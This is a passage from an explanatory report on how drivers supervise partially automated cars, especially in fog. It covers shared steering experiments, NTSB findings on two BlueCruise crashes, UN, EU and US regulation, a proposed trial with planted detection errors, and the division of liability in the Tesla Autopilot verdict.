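Another approach is to keep the driver doing part of the work. In shared steering, the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel, and the driver continuously corrects what the car does. In all-or-nothing control, the car steers until the driver applies enough force to the wheel, then gives the driver full control.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two kinds of steering during silent failures. Twenty-four drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. Each made four drives with each kind. On each of these drives, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

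Drivers with shared steering reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner. They also stayed further from a collision, as their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was 0.35 standard deviations longer. Their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations weaker.

The reaction times may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers measured them differently in the two modes. A reaction began when the driver's force opposed the car's under shared steering, but when the driver took control from the car under all-or-nothing control. A hand already on the wheel might resist the car's movement before the driver had noticed the motorcyclist. The difference in time to collision is better evidence of a benefit, though it is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.03).

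The drivers also had reason to expect failures, because George and colleagues had told them that the system might make detection errors and cause collisions, and it failed on every automated drive. Speed was constant at 50 km/h, the drivers had no pedals, and visibility did not vary. The researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

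Shared steering would probably help less with the failure in the fog scene. In the experiment, the car turned towards the motorcyclist, so drivers could feel the mistake through the wheel. A car that drives straight towards an undetected pedestrian gives no such cue, so shared steering could help only by keeping the driver more attentive in general.

Some research cited by the NTSB suggests that drivers stay more engaged when the car shares the steering with them, because it follows the lane less precisely and they notice the imperfection. However, the drive is less smooth, and the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. Sharing the steering also creates the possibility that a driver will resist a correct steering movement. BlueCruise lets drivers make small steering adjustments without switching it off, but neither driver was using this feature as intended just before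 the two crashes.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, says in a statement published by the agency that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane-centering because she knows she will get distracted.

### Limiting where the system runs, and how fast

A car can prevent a system from running outside its operational design domain. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on roads that Ford has approved and mapped, a restriction the NTSB praises because it doesn't depend on drivers following the manual. Its hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

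A map is not enough, though. The Philadelphia crash happened on an approved road, in a work zone where signs set a limit of 45 mph but Ford's map still listed 55. Maps also don't show fog, so a weather restriction depends on the car detecting when its perception is degraded. NHTSA suspects that this detection is defective in Tesla's cars.

Blocking partial automation in bad weather may make driving less convenient without making it much less safe. The NTSB describes an IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower crash rates. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could perform differently.

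The handover creates a new danger when a system switches off in fog that is already thick, because it returns full control to a driver who can see little and may have been paying little attention. It would be safer if the system could not be turned on in fog, or if it alerted the driver to take over while visibility was still falling.

Slowing down to match sight distance avoids a sudden handover and gives both the driver and the software more time. The argument for this is based mainly on stopping distances, not on trials of cars that slow down by themselves.

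The Philadelphia crash shows how much speed matters. A car needs more than two and a half times as much distance to brake from 72 mph as from 45 mph, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at the lower speed.

Ford's cars already have cruise control that can follow the speed limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it, and those who did could set it as much as 20 mph above the limit. Even with that feature on, the Philadelphia driver could have approached the stopped cars at 65 mph. In hands-on mode, BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph.

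A car that slows for fog may be hit from behind by traffic that doesn't. Drivers may also press the accelerator or switch the system off if it seems too cautious. And if the software overestimates how far it can see, it will choose a speed that looks safe but is too high.

### Braking and stopping without the driver

Automatic emergency braking doesn't need the driver to notice anything, and it could reduce injuries even when it acts too late to prevent a crash. In an NTSB example, a car travelling at 74 mph starts braking hard 146 feet before a stationary vehicle. It would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

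Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering, and the NTSB wants it to stay on. Keeping it on would not have changed either crash, because both drivers had left it on and the car never triggered it. In Philadelphia, probably only radar detected the stopped car, and the software may not have treated radar alone as enough for emergency braking. In fog, radar may be the only sensor that detects anything, so a car that also needs a camera detection may not brake at all.

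Lowering that requirement would cause more needless stops, which are especially dangerous in fog. And if the automatic braking were always enabled, drivers would have no way to turn off a faulty system that kept braking for no reason.

If a driver doesn't respond to repeated alerts, the car can stop itself. This helps when the driver has fallen asleep or become ill, but not when the system fails silently, because then there is no alert to ignore. Stopping in a lane on a dark or foggy motorway can also create a hazard like the stationary vehicles that both Fords hit, so pulling onto the shoulder is safer if the car can do so reliably.

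### What authorities require or recommend

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in countries that have adopted them, including EU members and Japan. The United States has its own standards, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles.

| Source | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where adopted, for Level 3 lane-keeping | Check that the driver is available, compensate for reduced sensor range, and stop if nobody answers a takeover request |
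| UN Regulation 171 | Binding where adopted, for Level 2 | Monitor the driver's engagement, escalate warnings, and respond if the driver remains unavailable |
| EU distraction-warning rule | Binding for new models since 2024 and all new vehicles since July 2026 | Monitor gaze and warn distracted drivers, in manual and assisted driving |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary, but necessary for top ratings | Detect long looks away, repeated short glances and phone use |
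| US standard FMVSS 127 | Binding for most new light vehicles from September 2029 | Automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians and at night |
| NTSB | Recommendations only | Better monitoring, speed limits for the automation, and braking that stays on |

Regulation 157 comes closest to matching speed to visibility. The ways it lists to compensate for a shorter detection range include slowing down when visibility is too low, refusing to start, and handing control back. After an unanswered takeover request, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it starts its stopping manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, it covers 167 metres in that time, so it must still be able to drive safely when it makes the request.

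FMVSS 127 will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and a pedestrian at speeds up to about 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate for a vehicle ahead, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes both happened at speeds in this higher range.

The United States has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring. When the NTSB reported in March 2026, the country also had no federal guidelines for the design of Level 2 systems, because the transport department's policy on automated vehicles covered only Levels 3 to 5. Carmakers had to report certain crashes under partial automation, but no federal rule required cars to record how the automation had behaved.

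In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines on keeping drivers engaged, reducing complacency and misuse, using safety features together, and setting maximum speeds that fit a system's capabilities.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish the road from a phone in front of it. It should also require cars to record data about the automation and notify manufacturers of reportable crashes.
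- Ford should improve its driver monitoring, keep automatic braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding.

None of the six recommendations mentions fog or glare, though the NTSB's report lists weather among the conditions that systems should adapt to. The agency can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. Ford replied that no quality defects or equipment failures had been found in BlueCruise, according to Collision Repair Mag. That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which mainly concern Ford's design choices.

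### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

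These articles barely apply to cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles mostly to type-approval law, under which an authority approves a model before it goes on sale. Article 14 doesn't apply to those vehicles directly, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing future type-approval rules for AI safety components. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a legal analysis noting that the Act doesn't require private end-users to conduct oversight, so private drivers have no such duty under it.

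The seminar's account of effective oversight is still useful for driving. The overseer needs enough control over the system, enough information about the situation and the right intentions. A conscientious driver in fog has a brake pedal and wants to use it well, but lacks information that rules about keeping hands on the wheel or eyes on the road can't provide.

### Testing the person and the machine together

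Many safety tests examine the car or the driver separately. The Ford Mach-E performed well in automatic braking tests, but it approached stopped vehicles at no more than about 50 mph. Consumer Reports and the IIHS both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other Level 2 systems. Neither result shows how often an ordinary driver would catch a hazard that BlueCruise missed.

Separate tests of the driver and the car can also mislead when their results are combined. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians, and drivers in manual control also miss 10%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 1%. But if drivers pay less attention when supervising and catch only half of the detector's misses, the two together would miss 5%, which only a test of both together would reveal.

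A driver's feeling of control does not prove that supervision works. In George and colleagues' experiment, drivers who took longer to react tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Crash records show how the driver and car perform together, but many are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash only when NTSB investigators contacted it about a month later. Crash records also leave out times when a driver corrected the car in time or braked unnecessarily.

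An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, calls for mandatory randomised trials of human oversight. Its author argues that the proposed Act assumed oversight would work and did not require evidence. The trials would test, for each high-risk use, whether people can benefit from good advice and correct or ignore bad advice. The author also argues that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The Act as adopted does not require such trials.

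A randomised trial should even out differences in skill or caution between the groups, unlike road studies in which drivers choose when to switch the automation on. The main drawback is that it tests one version of the software, and an update may change how the car performs or how much drivers trust it. Regulators could require a shorter repeat test when an update changes detection, alerts or braking.

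### A trial with planted errors

A trial of supervised driving could assign ordinary customers to drive manually or to supervise the automation, and split each group between clear air, fog and darkness. Everyone would get the same instructions as a buyer. The supervising group would first use the system for several sessions in which it made no errors, so that any complacency had time to develop.

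As in the fog experiment proposed earlier, drivers in a simulator or on a closed track with soft dummies would then encounter a pedestrian the detector missed, a harmless shape it correctly ignored and a false alarm. Each response would count as a correct override, a missed override, a needless override or a correct decision not to intervene. The researchers would also record the speed of any collision, because braking late is better than not braking.

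Counting needless overrides prevents a design from passing just because it frightens drivers. These invented results for fog compare three designs:

| Design | Brakes for a pedestrian the detector missed | Brakes for a harmless shape | Drivers' d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Standard system with a general warning not to trust it | 80% | 53% | 0.8 |
| System that slows down in fog | 80% | 30% | 1.4 |

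The warning and the lower speed produce the same number of correct overrides. But the warning only makes drivers more likely to brake at anything, while the lower speed helps them tell a pedestrian from a harmless shape. The warning might still be worthwhile if missing a pedestrian does far more harm than stopping needlessly.

The vehicle should miss only one pedestrian per driver, so that the error comes as a surprise. This makes the trial expensive but feasible. If 59 drivers in a given condition all caught the error, the researchers could be 95% confident that at least 95% of such drivers would. If 28% of drivers crashed, as in Victor and colleagues' experiments, that would be about 16 of the 59. A trial of this size would therefore expose a serious weakness, but it could not rule out rare failures.

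Regulators would need to set the standard before seeing the results. A reasonable minimum is that, in the same visibility, supervised cars hit no more pedestrians than manually driven ones and don't make dangerous, unnecessary stops more often. A system that passed in clear air but failed in fog could still go on sale if it did not operate in fog, or slowed down enough to pass there too.

### Who is responsible when supervision fails?

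Manufacturers generally hold that a driver who has been told to supervise remains in charge. There is a good argument for this, since the driver chooses to use the system, can see the road and can brake at any time. If carmakers had to pay for every misuse, they might also withhold features that help careful drivers.

Critics reply that telling people to do a task doesn't make the task possible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. George and colleagues cite research showing that people blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes the drivers could not have prevented. In their own experiment, drivers reported feeling highly responsible with both kinds of steering, which suggests that being told they were responsible was enough to make them feel that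 way.

A recent American case shows how a court can divide the blame for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph while he bent down to find a phone he had dropped. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

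In August 2025, a jury held Tesla liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, although it found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*, Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs had blamed the car when McGee had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name Autopilot misled people about a system that only assists the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

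The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending that summer. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026), a business coalition led by the Chamber argues that courts should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeal court accepts that argument, carmakers may have less reason to adopt better monitoring or restrictions on use before regulators require them.

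McGee is not a clear example of Elish's crumple zone, because he could have looked at the road. A driver who watches the road in fog but can't see a pedestrian the car has also missed would be a much clearer example. Data from the car can't settle every such case. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes that researchers can't trace responsibility from behaviour alone.

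A trial with planted errors could help courts by showing how many ordinary drivers catch an error in the same conditions. If nearly all of them catch it, it is fairer to blame a driver who doesn't. If most miss it, the manufacturer has given the driver a task that most people can't do, and it should bear more of the responsibility.
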